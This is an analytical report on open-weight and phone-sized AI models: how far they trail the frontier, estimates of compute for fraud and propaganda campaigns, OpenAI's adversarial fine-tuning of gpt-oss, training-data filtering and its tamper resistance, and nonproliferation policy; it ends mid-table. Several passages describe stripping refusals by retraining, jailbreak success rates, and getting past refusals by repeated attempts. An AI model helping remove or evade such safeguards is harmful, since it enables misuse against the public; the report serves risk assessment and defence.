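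The gap between open and closed models may be even longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on a forum, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores.

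AISI compared two large open-weight models with earlier Claude models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular cyber skill. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI, however, found that the gap in general capabilities was slightly wider than its previous estimate of three months.

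Epoch AI compared frontier models with models that fit in the memory of the best single gaming GPU of the time, most recently Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and costs under $2,500. It assumed weights stored at about 4 bits each (0.54 bytes per parameter), plus 6.6 GiB of working memory for 8,000 tokens of text and 2 GiB for software. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. The smaller models lagged by an average of 6 to 7 months on two science and knowledge tests and on a composite index, but by 12 months on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI suspects that developers of small models tune them to particular benchmarks, so the vote may be the better guide to everyday use.

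Reasoning models can need more working memory than assumed. Some now average 20,000 tokens of output, which Epoch AI estimates would need about 15 GiB. That would leave room on the same card for roughly 25 billion parameters.

A newer score suggests that the lag behind the frontier had not shrunk sharply by early 2026. Epoch AI's index scores Qwen 3.5 Flash at 145 and lists it as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026. The frontier passed that score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (142) and OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 (147), so the Qwen model was 10 to 12 months behind. This estimate is rough because the index's error range for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151.

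Epoch AI does not estimate the lag for phones, but the table behind its GPU estimate allows a rough calculation. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student of May 2025 needs about 4.4 GB for its weights. Its 61% on GPQA Diamond matched what o1-mini had achieved eight months earlier, and its 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, matched GPT-4o from a year earlier. Ratings based on users' votes suggest a longer lag. No rated model in the table with up to 10 billion parameters equals GPT-4 from June 2023, though the table has no ratings for the newer reasoning models of that size. Bonsai, which is too recent to appear in the table, may have shortened the lag.

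Any model that runs on a phone will also run on a gaming GPU, and a company with a server can run any model that fits on either. So on the same test and the same date, the lag behind the frontier can't be shorter for phone models than for GPU models, or shorter for GPU models than for open-weight models of any size.

The four-month lag for the largest open models is a poor guide to progress on phones, because the two depend on different advances. Even at 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up about 200 times as much memory as Bonsai's phone version. If a Chinese company closes the gap with the frontier by publishing a still larger model, phone owners gain nothing directly, although other developers might later distill it. If someone invents a better way to round weights, phones can catch up even if the largest open models don't improve. So phones may not match this winter's frontier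 models by next spring, and withholding a small American model may delay access to similar capabilities by more than four months, because the nearest foreign equivalent of the same size may be further behind.

### Puri's study of misuse on cheap hardware

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) is the study that deals most directly with small models and misuse. Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research organization, argues that AI rules focus too much on large amounts of computing power. He counts a model as low-compute if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters.

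Puri first measured how quickly the model size needed for a given benchmark score fell. He took results for more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests. He defined the size needed for a given average as the 25th percentile of the sizes of all models that passed it. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI says the leaderboard stopped in February 2025, so that year probably ended around then. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, so the trend shows how quickly smaller models reached middling ability. Puri warns that some models score well on benchmarks without being correspondingly useful.

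The second part estimates how much computing power four kinds of misuse would take. Puri based each one on a real case to get a realistic scale: an email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015, a network of automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum, telephone scams with cloned voices, and an app that made fake nude pictures. He divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech, and measured what one piece of each kind costs to generate. For a campaign that lasts a time $T$, his formula comes down to

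$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i N_i\,p_i$$

where $N_i$ is the number of pieces of kind $i$ and $p_i$ is the work that one of them takes. He calculated $C$ separately for processing speed and for the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory.

For the measurements, he ran popular open models on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He used Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2 for text, an image generator from Stability AI, and speech models from Meta and OpenAI. Because the length of the messages and the size of model they would require are uncertain, he repeatedly drew both values at random from plausible ranges. He then widened the results tenfold in each direction to allow for extra work he had not counted and for more efficient software.

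For every campaign, one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra could supply the computing power for most of the estimated range, and neither chip was under American export control. Ten V100s would exceed even the highest estimates, and Puri says they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

The M2 Ultra is a powerful desktop chip, so the study doesn't directly show that a phone would be enough, but its assumptions imply that one might be enough for text. The largest version of the disinformation campaign, 100,000 short posts over 15 days, requires fewer than 8 tokens per second. Bonsai generates 11 per second on an iPhone, although the phone would have to stay plugged in and keep up that speed for all 15 days.

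This is strong evidence that computing power is no obstacle to these kinds of fraud and propaganda, but it doesn't show that they would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models of this size can carry out the campaigns, though he expects that they soon will if they can't already. The simulation also assumes that some of the hardest parts are already done. In the email fraud, for example, the attacker starts with access to the company's email accounts. If criminals lack stolen accounts and a way to collect the money, a free model helps them less than the hardware figures suggest.

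Puri argues against stricter government limits on computing power because ordinary work would suffer. He compared the campaigns with five legitimate jobs, including predicting protein structures and training a recommendation system, and reports that every job needs more computing than any of the campaigns. His own table makes this hard to believe. It lists at most 100 trillion operations for a day of call-centre transcription. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, a 7-billion-parameter model writing 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each would perform about 68,000 trillion. But training the recommendation system takes at least a million trillion, so he is still right that a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a good deal of normal business and research.

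### From benchmark scores to dangerous tasks

A small model that matches an older frontier model on a benchmark may not match it on dangerous tasks. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance hides which abilities the models have. AISI's results support this even for large models. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from far fewer tests. The Decoder reports that in later tests by the British and American governments, the larger Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

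There is reason to expect small models to do worse still on long attacks, because errors accumulate over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, would complete 32 steps 72% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 19%. To be reliable over many steps, a model has to use tools and follow instructions well, and these are among the abilities that declined most in Bonsai's phone version. Its nearly intact scores in mathematics and coding could therefore overstate how well it would carry out an attack.

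Long attacks also require the model to process a great deal of text. AISI allowed each run on the simulated network up to 100 million tokens. An iPhone generating all of them at Bonsai's speed would take 105 days. The real time would be shorter, because much of that total is probably text the model reads, which is faster to process, but a phone would still be poorly suited to the job. Anyone who finds the phone too slow can copy the same file to a gaming computer, so for a serious attacker the phone-sized model's main drawback is its limited skill. The chief benefit of running it on a phone would be privacy.

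Refusals are unlikely to stop such a user. DeepSeek tested the full R1 with jailbreak prompts and found that 86% of its answers were unsafe when the model ran alone, compared with 4% when it ran with the company's external filter. A home user can leave that filter out. AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got around the refusal.

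Direct measurements of small models in cyber and biology are scarce, although OpenAI did run safety tests on gpt-oss. AISI's published comparison covers two very large open-weight models, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from it about other capabilities. PrismML's 15 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, tool use, instructions, general knowledge and images. The DeepSeek students' science scores include biology questions, but answering an exam question is very different from helping someone make a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill. Puri similarly notes that a person with a design for a virus would still need a laboratory to produce it.

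Persuasion and fakery are better documented at this size. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open models of only 7 billion parameters wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of many larger models. He also cites studies in which people recognized synthetic faces and speech from very small models only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fraud and propaganda need these abilities, which existed before anyone could run a reasoning model on a phone. Criminals already have free tools that are good enough, so a new release adds less to this danger than the size of the danger suggests.

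For cyber attacks the marginal risk could be larger, since the most worrying ability is still new. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded, and AISI says its lag figures do not predict when open-weight models will match them. If phone-sized models trailed by a year in cyber, as DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student model did on MMLU-Pro, they would reach that level in the spring of 2027. Compressed models are weak at using tools, which suggests it will take longer, but both estimates are guesses, and testing such models on AISI's tasks would give much better evidence.

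## Testing weights before release and building in safeguards

Developers can measure some of these dangers before they publish a model. They need to test retrained versions as well as the finished one, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them to do things the original would refuse or fail to do. OpenAI did this in August 2025, trying to make its own open-weight model dangerous before releasing it. Other researchers have tried to build models that still lack knowledge of a dangerous subject after someone retrains them.

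### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the two models OpenAI published that month have 116.8 and 20.9 billion parameters. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a few billion of their parameters for each token. This makes them fast, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single 80 GB AI chip. The smaller one is a 12.8 GiB file and runs on devices with 16 GB of memory.

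As released, both gpt-oss models refuse dangerous requests. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how reliably their models refused, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this describes only the released version. They wanted to know how capable a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch.

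OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical threats, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because the model was not close to a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. The framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats.

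To simulate an attacker, OpenAI rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general ability. OpenAI then trained one version further on biology and another on cyber security, with tools such as a web browser and a command line. It kept both versions private.

The main closed model for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both fields. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and added three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines results from their paper and the model card. The hacking puzzles are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

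| Test | Expert level | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below experts and o3, slightly above R1-0528 |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below experts and o3, above the open models |
| Hands-on biological knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for a panel's consensus | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
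| Long-form questions about biological threats | 20% | Above experts, below o3, about level with the open models |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | not measured | 0%, the same as o3 |

Retraining noticeably improved the model's results in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing.

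In cyber security, retraining hardly helped. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but they would probably expose someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

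The retrained model did no better overall than o3, which was below High, so OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. The other argument for release was that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download.

### What outsiders could check

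METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI accepted only those it could carry out within 14 business days. The review improved the method. For example, OpenAI replaced a version of the ProtocolQA test that had overestimated performance and added training data closer to that test.

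METR was less satisfied with the definition of High. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all but one of the four biology tests then in use, so the classification seemed to depend heavily on the remaining test, ProtocolQA. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the threshold for High. That threshold can't have been far off, because in July 2025 OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

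The test may also have missed the worst case. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools were simple, and that they did not try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR adds that the review excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, as well as accidents, such as a biology start-up retraining the model for its own research and publishing the result for others to build on.

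### Whether the result covers the laptop model

OpenAI ran its adversarial tests only on the larger model because it was the more capable of the two. But the smaller model, which runs on a laptop, is harder to supervise. Whether the test result also applies to the smaller model depends on the subject.

The 20-billion-parameter model is clearly weaker on tests of knowledge. It scored 71.5% on the GPQA Diamond science questions without tools, compared with 80.1% for the larger model, and answered 6.7% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 16.8%. If the larger model falls short of the High threshold in biology, the smaller one almost certainly does too. The smaller model is about as good at programming, scoring 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified compared with 62.4%. Its size therefore adds little reassurance about cyber attacks beyond what the larger model's failure on the simulated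 networks provides.

The comparison with existing open models applies less well to the smaller release. R1 is too large for a laptop, so we can't tell from its biology scores what someone could already do on a laptop in August 2025. OpenAI published no comparison with other open models of about 20 billion parameters. The case for the smaller release therefore depends mostly on the claim that it stays below High.

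### A series of small steps

In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible but rests on "a moving target" and an internal framework, without external oversight. The complaint about oversight is a little too strong, since METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang all reviewed the method. But none of them could have stopped the release, and METR did not assess whether it was a good idea.

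The model card supports the point that the baseline for comparison keeps moving. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained model generally did better than it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI then found that they were capable enough that gpt-oss added little. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance.

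That is how a marginal test should work, because a release adds less when an equivalent is already available. But small increases add up when every developer applies the same test. The retrained gpt-oss and R1-0528 were 3 to 5 points apart in SecureBio's tests. If each of five successive releases beat the best existing open model by that margin, they would add 15 to 25 points in total.

Wallace and colleagues anticipated this objection. They write that developers should also consider absolute risk, to avoid a series of releases that slowly pushes open models to a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements". Under a fixed ceiling, a model that reaches High after adversarial training fails, however little it adds to the previous one.

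The reply works in principle, but a ceiling that nobody outside the company can see is hard to enforce and easy to change. It also binds only the developer that adopts it. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Meta has its own criteria for withholding a model. In their earlier report, Özcan and colleagues noted that one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous.

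If another developer then published a model above the ceiling, a model of the same ability from OpenAI would pass one of the company's two tests and fail the other. Releasing it would add little to what was already available, but it would still exceed the absolute limit. OpenAI did not have to choose between the tests in August 2025, since gpt-oss passed both. The choice may also arise for small models. Wallace and colleagues thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that safe releases would then need new methods.

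### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public. By the time Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote, people had published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. A more durable safeguard would keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens of text. A developer can remove a subject from that text before training begins.

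O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology chosen as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such subjects. Their strong filter then removed any document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

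O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered and some on unfiltered text. They first tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test, but found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone and added a format in which the model rates each answer separately. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

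Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives further training by someone who wants to remove it. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, failed within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Retraining them on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly broke one of the best earlier safeguards. Many people retrain open models for legitimate reasons and could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

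The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. An attacker with the $1 million budget that OpenAI assumed could run it for far longer, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. They note that the public test and its document collections cost over $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. Their argument is plausible, but nobody knows how much such data an attacker would need.

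Filtering fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But none of the combinations withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. A small model with a web browser might therefore be able to retrieve what was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document can also read it without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for simple facts, though a model might still help a novice understand a difficult paper.

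O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Fraud and propaganda rely mostly on ordinary fluent writing, so there is no separate body of text to remove. Cyber attacks probably fall in between, because much of the skill they require is ordinary programming.

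OpenAI's attempt shows that a mild filter may have no measurable effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related text and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without the biology reduction. This doesn't contradict the results in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a filter meant to remove the subject altogether, because halving a dataset still leaves the model a great deal to learn from.

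### Stronger methods in 2026

Removing whole documents from training data is crude, because an otherwise harmless page may contain one dangerous paragraph and a flagged page may be mostly useful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases instead. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as the subject to forget and biology as the closely related subject to keep.

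They measured the effect as a loss of computing efficiency. Let $L_0(C)$ be the error on medical text of an unfiltered model trained with computing power $C$, and $L_f(C)$ the error of a filtered model trained with the same amount. They found the smaller amount $C'$ at which the unfiltered model does equally badly:

$$L_0(C') = L_f(C), \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

When tokens were removed from its training data, the largest model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent was about a 30th. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse in subjects far from medicine, though token filtering made them slightly worse at biology.

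Rathi and Radford also found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents did worse and also refused many harmless questions. Developers can therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, although anyone who downloads the model can still train the refusals away.

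In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi, in *DETER*, also used the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such training step after every 50 ordinary ones. They then retrained the finished models on medical papers and counted how many tokens it took to bring their error on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. The table gives these counts in millions. "Unlearning" is a method called RMU that tries to erase the subject after training, here applied to a model trained on already filtered documents.

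| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression required about 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone. The advantage grew with size, which is encouraging, though Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model. General performance hardly changed, but the model's error on biology questions rose somewhat more than with filtering alone.

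The results are less comforting in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text on which that model trained, and 100,000 tokens were enough to undo the document filter. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed for a filtered model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts. Anyone who cites a figure for tamper resistance should therefore say which ability the attacker was trying to recover.

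Some developers already rely on data filtering for specialized biology models trained on DNA or proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by retraining it on the missing genomes.

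*Position* (2026), a paper on how people could misuse alignment methods, raises the political objection that the same filters can remove facts, historical events or viewpoints that a government dislikes. A censor who filters public datasets could affect models whose developers don't know about the filtering. This is a good reason for developers to say what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier companies mention filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked.

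### Students of unfiltered teachers

The experiments above trained models directly on text that either included or excluded a subject. Many small models also learn from a larger model, which may contain the knowledge the developer wanted to leave out. Whether the safeguard still works depends on how the small model learns from the larger one.

Lee and colleagues ran the closest experiment in 2025, and it is discussed both by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford. Lee's team made a teacher model unlearn a subject, then trained a new student from scratch on its outputs. The student did as well as a model trained only on harmless data, and the suppression held up better than in the teacher. The students had at most 500 million parameters and were tested with at most 500 steps of hostile retraining. The result suggests that distillation can preserve a teacher's safeguard, but it doesn't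 show what happens when the teacher has not unlearned the subject.

If the student learns only from the teacher's written replies, the developer can filter those replies as it would filter web pages. The filter would have to be thorough. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short French phrases scattered through English documents. A teacher model with knowledge of virology might similarly include fragments of it in answers about medicine or farming. Token filtering should catch more of these fragments than document filtering.

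A student model that learns from the teacher's probabilities receives information that text filters don't check. Knowledge of virology may not leak as easily as the shape of a handwritten 3 did in the experiment by Hinton and colleagues, but their result is a reason to test for leaks before relying on the filter. The risk may be lower with on-policy distillation, because a student with no knowledge of a subject generates little text about it for the teacher to correct.

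A small model's knowledge also depends on the model it was built from. DeepSeek built its small models of January 2025 on existing Qwen and Llama models, so filtering R1's sample answers could not have removed knowledge already in those models. Pruning and quantization start from the large model's own weights and may keep most of its knowledge. A company that compresses someone else's model, as PrismML did with Qwen, would have to rely on whatever filtering the original developer did.

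O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be expensive for an attacker, but a capable teacher model that knows the missing subject and doesn't refuse could write some of it. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to produce part of the data for their biology version. Any single filtered model offers less protection as more unfiltered open-weight models become available.

To check its own distilled student, a developer can train a second model of the same size on filtered text alone, retrain both on the subject the filter removed, and compare how long each takes to reach the unfiltered model's score. If the distilled student takes much less time, the teacher has probably passed on something the filter was meant to remove.

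## Preventing spread or preparing for it

Refusal training and filtered training data can slow down someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model, but neither stops every attack, so governments need a plan for dangerous abilities that could spread anyway. In the spring of 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that they wanted states to keep such abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as states try to do with the materials for nuclear weapons. A month later, Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this can't work for long, and that governments should use the time before an ability spreads to build defences against it.

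### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They treat rival powers and rogue actors as separate problems. They argue that great powers can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, from cyber attacks to strikes on data centres. For terrorists and other small groups, they propose nonproliferation.

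Toner accepts the premises of the case for preventing spread, namely that advanced AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. States already restrict access to dangerous pathogens and to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, because a small group could do enormous harm with them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to treat the most dangerous AI similarly.

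As Toner summarizes their plan, governments would track where advanced chips are, partly through features in the chips' firmware (built-in software). Developers would lock down the weights of any model that people could misuse catastrophically. They would also add technical safeguards that make a model less likely to help an attacker.

Weights that must be kept secure can't be published, so the plan forbids the open release of any model above the danger threshold, whatever its size. It would not restrict harmless models that run on phones. The technical safeguards matter mainly for hosted models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called such safeguards immature for open-weight models.

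### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

Toner's main objection is that nonproliferation has the wrong target. A government can track how fast AI is advancing by watching the few largest training projects. To stop novices from engineering smallpox, however, it has to restrict every system above a fixed level of ability, and reaching that level gets much cheaper once someone has done it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. Let $i$ be the money a developer spends on computing for a training run. At time $t$, the function $f_h^t$ turns that money into a number of operations, and $f_a^t$ turns the operations into performance $p$:

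$$p = f_a^t\big(f_h^t(i)\big)$$

Better chips and algorithms reduce the money needed to reach a given level of performance, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same advances also let a given investment buy higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Advances that help a small laboratory catch up with last year's best model therefore also help the leading laboratories build a better one.

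Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost halved about every seven months. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost about $12.5 million after 21 months and $1 million after almost four years.

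The leaders should therefore find most of the dangerous abilities first, and may already have something stronger when others catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders raise their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. They allow for exceptions, mainly in biology. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so a dangerous tool of that kind could first appear outside the big companies.

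The basic model of how AI capabilities spread assumes that everyone trains their own system. But once a leading developer publishes its weights, people with no training budget can use the model's capabilities the same day. If falling costs were the only factor, a small group would need to wait years to afford training a $100 million model, yet models that run on a gaming GPU have trailed the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. Most of the fast spread must therefore come from well-funded companies that publish models and from people who distill or compress them.

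That helps the case for nonproliferation more than Toner's argument about cost suggests. If every company able to train such models kept its weights private, defenders might have years to prepare. But every one of those companies would have to do so, in China as well as the United States. Heim later worked on this problem with Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues. Their paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), argues that controlling what people develop and how it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper calls for more work on reducing the harm from an ability that has already spread.

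### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI models have become easier to make in a way that nuclear weapons have not. To show how this affects controls, Toner asks readers to imagine that a small nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

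Nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The paper describes these controls as at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

Model weights have no such bottleneck. Someone who copies a 6 GB model can give it to a million people and still have it, which is impossible with stolen uranium. A state that loses track of one canister of uranium can still rely on its other controls, but a single leak of a model's weights defeats all further attempts to withhold that model. Pathogens are a closer comparison because a small sample can grow into a large one, though growing it takes skill and equipment.

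The comparison works better for chips, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she criticized the claim that China would supply the United Arab Emirates with advanced chips if the United States did not, and agreed with the interviewer that China couldn't make them. Large clusters remain concentrated, with about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China, according to later work by Pilz with Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

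### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts earlier.

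She therefore supports some withholding, and values the common practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want much the same thing: a delay of a year or two, protection against Chinese theft and time for defenders. She reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as intending to deny access indefinitely, but her practical disagreement with most other advocates is much smaller.

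The buffer may be shorter than she assumed in 2025. She wrote that a high-end gaming chip can often run something that needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. Epoch AI measured lags of half that or less for gaming GPUs. A shorter buffer strengthens her case against permanent denial but leaves less time for the preparation she proposes.

Attackers may not have to wait for the buffer to end, because safeguards on hosted models sometimes fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open-weight models may even help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed models, since no company monitors the search.

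### What a six-month delay would buy

Anthropic announced its closed model Claude Mythos in April 2026. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, Mythos could find hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox browser and decades-old ones in the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* describes how people then feared that an open-weight model could do the same before the world's digital infrastructure was ready.

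Suppose a large open-weight model reaches that level after seven months, the upper end of AISI's range for cyber skills, and a phone-sized model after a year. Suppose also that defenders start in April 2026 and fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. The last column assumes they fix only 2% a month.

| Step | Assumed date | Months to prepare | Still vulnerable at 10% a month | Still vulnerable at 2% a month |
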